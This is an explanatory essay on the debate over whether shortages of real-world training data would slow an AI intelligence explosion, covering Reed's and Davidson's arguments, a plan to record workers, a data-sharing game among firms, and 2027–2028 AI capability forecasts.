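The title of Reed's essay refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed expects AI researchers in an isolated data centre to produce models with ever higher test scores and mistake this for general ability. As a current example, Reed notes that project maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test.

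Reed argues that most jobs lack even the data that programming has. Programs on the web are finished work, while most text about other jobs only describes them or gives advice. Anthropic's Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion without being very good at it. Training a model on descriptions and advice is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Reed asks readers to imagine how well AI would program if the internet had never existed, and thinks most other occupations are in that position.

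Simulation may not supply the missing data, because some information appears only when people make choices. For example, a company learns what customers will pay by offering them a product. Reed borrows this point from the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, who argued that central planners lack the information that markets produce. According to Transformer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suspects that models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field. Sceptics also cite the slow development of self-driving cars.

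Davidson replies that learning algorithms transfer between fields even though trained networks do not. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Engineers first used the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, yet people can use it to learn string theory. A laboratory could develop a learning algorithm on mathematics and code, test it on computer games, accounting software and a few real jobs, and keep the versions that transferred best. Evolution never selected for transfer to modern work, so the laboratory's algorithm should transfer better than human learning does.

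The examples support the claim about algorithms, but the algorithms still needed data in each new field. AlphaZero had to play millions of chess games, and image models needed many pictures. Davidson's argument requires the new algorithm to transfer to new fields and learn from little data. People do both, which shows that it is possible. Davidson suggests several ways to achieve this, including better training methods, synthetic practice based on a few real examples, and models that keep learning while they work. But Davidson is unsure how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far, and Reed thinks better data explains most past gains.

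Reed adds that even a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency doesn't help where there is no data, and that a laboratory can't tell which learning algorithm is best without varied real problems to test it on. This objection is strong against a completely isolated data centre but weaker against Davidson's proposal, which includes tests on real jobs followed by a large effort to collect data. A new shop manager doesn't know what the customers want at first, but learns within months. An AI that learned as efficiently would need access to the shop, but not a century of sales records.

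Patel also thinks an intelligence explosion could happen. In a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he says that once models can learn on the job as people do, pooling the experience of copies working throughout the economy might be enough for a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", even without better algorithms. In Davidson's scenario, AI improves its algorithms before it enters the workplace, while in Patel's, much of the improvement happens at work.

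### Three hundred years of work in four months

Forethought's report proposes that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear cameras for four months. The arithmetic is

1,000 × 4/12 = 333 years

of experience, if a year means a working year. At 40 hours a week for 17 weeks, it comes to 680,000 hours per job, more than the 500,000 hours of driving in Waymo's scaling study. Covering the 923 American occupations in Mercor's survey would take 923,000 people. Paying each of them $10,000 would cost $9.2 billion, about half of what OpenAI expected to spend on training in 2026. A leading laboratory could afford that, although recruiting so many people would take time.

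The recordings would cover many unusual events. Something that happens to a worker once in ten years would appear about 33 times, and something that happens once in a 40-year career about 8 times. But they would show little of what takes longer than four months. Recordings of accountants from May to August would include few year-end accounts, and recordings of managers would rarely show whether the people they hired turned out well. Three centuries of four-month recordings are less useful for learning about long projects than recordings of a few people's whole careers. Companies could fill some of these gaps from old records, but the results of a new medicine against ageing, for example, may take decades.

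Current methods probably can't learn from such unstructured recordings, so the plan relies on the better learning algorithms that an intelligence explosion would produce. The plan also wouldn't work for roles that too few people hold. For example, if only one person at a company knows how its old billing system works, an AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice.

### Would companies share their records?

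Employers may refuse to let AI companies record their staff, because their staff's knowledge often gives them an advantage over competitors. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Davidson thinks much better AI would make this knowledge so valuable that an AI company could pay a business more for it than the business could earn on its own.

Even then, the sale might not happen. A footnote in Forethought's report describes a hypothetical sandwich industry with three companies, Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp. The table gives annual profits, assuming an equal split among the companies that sell their data.

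| Companies that sell | Industry profit | Each seller | Each company that keeps its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | – | $1 |
| Two | $5 | $0.50 | $4 |
| All three | $9 | $3 | – |

All three companies would gain if they all sold. But when two have agreed to sell, the third can earn $4 by refusing, because it owns the only missing ingredient. The other two would then be worse off than before, so no pair wants to agree first. A contract that took effect only if all three signed would solve the problem, since a company that refused would be back to earning $1. In an industry with thousands of firms, getting everyone to sign would be nearly impossible, but a single refusal would matter much less. Davidson isn't sure how realistic the example is.

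The AI company could avoid the problem by giving Bread Corp exclusive use of any model trained on its data. But AI would learn more slowly than if it were trained on every company's data together, and customers would have to trust the AI company to keep its promise. Employees might also refuse to train their replacements. Davidson expects competition to overcome most of this resistance, because firms that hold out will struggle once a rival has adopted AI. Davidson guesses that AI could learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Hospitals, courts and government offices face less competitive pressure.

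Another plausible option, according to Reed, is for AI companies to enter an industry themselves, hire workers and record them. They would no longer need permission, but they would have to build or buy real businesses, which is the slow involvement with the economy that he expects.

### Data in the current forecasts

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when AI will reach two milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. If nobody deliberately slows development, all of them think the first will probably arrive in 2027. They give the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

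| Method | Forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of AI's current effect | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Gain in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |

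Data doesn't appear as a separate input in the summary of these methods, so the extrapolations in effect depend on laboratories continuing to find useful data about as easily as they have until now. This may be reasonable for a forecast a few months ahead, but it is riskier for the jump from the first milestone to the second, since data on research tasks would not cover most other jobs.

Lifland and colleagues also use a simple model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if a software-only explosion happens. If that prediction doesn't already account for data, Davidson's upper estimate of the slowdown from data would lengthen it to about two years.

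METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced the forecast more than any other evidence. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. That is close to the doubling Davidson associated with AI matching human researchers, yet people still direct most of Anthropic's research. Either AI is speeding up research earlier than Davidson expected, or the estimate is too high. Lorica notes that METR is confident the acceleration isn't explained by faster growth in training compute. Purchased data might explain part of it, since Anthropic had discussed spending heavily on training environments.

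Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check what METR concluded about data, or whether it looked at data separately.

### What would change their minds

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes measuring how much data contributes to software gains. If most of the gains disappeared when a laboratory kept its data fixed, Davidson would have to rely much more on AI's ability to create new data. If most of the gains remained, Reed could no longer argue that better data explains most of the progress.

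A laboratory could also measure the paradigm tax directly by removing every mention of a technique from a model's training data, giving the model only the original paper, and comparing its work with that of a model trained on everything. If the first model needed thousands of extra examples to catch up, and newer generations needed just as many, Davidson would have to expect a longer delay. If each generation needed far fewer than the last, the tax would be disappearing.

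Reed says more than a year of heavy investment in reinforcement learning has produced no compelling evidence that the skills it teaches generalise widely. Such evidence would be a model that does well at a job for which nobody built a training environment. A laboratory could test this by leaving one occupation out of its training data, then giving the model three months of recordings of that job, about what a trainee would see. If experienced workers rated the model as highly as a trainee after those three months, Patel's mind-stretching amounts of data would be unnecessary. If the model needed recordings from a thousand people, Davidson's four-month plan might still work for common jobs but would fail for rare ones.

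The test that will take longest to settle is how much time passes between the two milestones in the November forecast. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 and surpasses experts in most other fields within months, with little new data from those fields, Reed is wrong. If AI's test scores keep rising for years while employers outside software see little improvement, Davidson has underestimated how much AI has to learn on the job.
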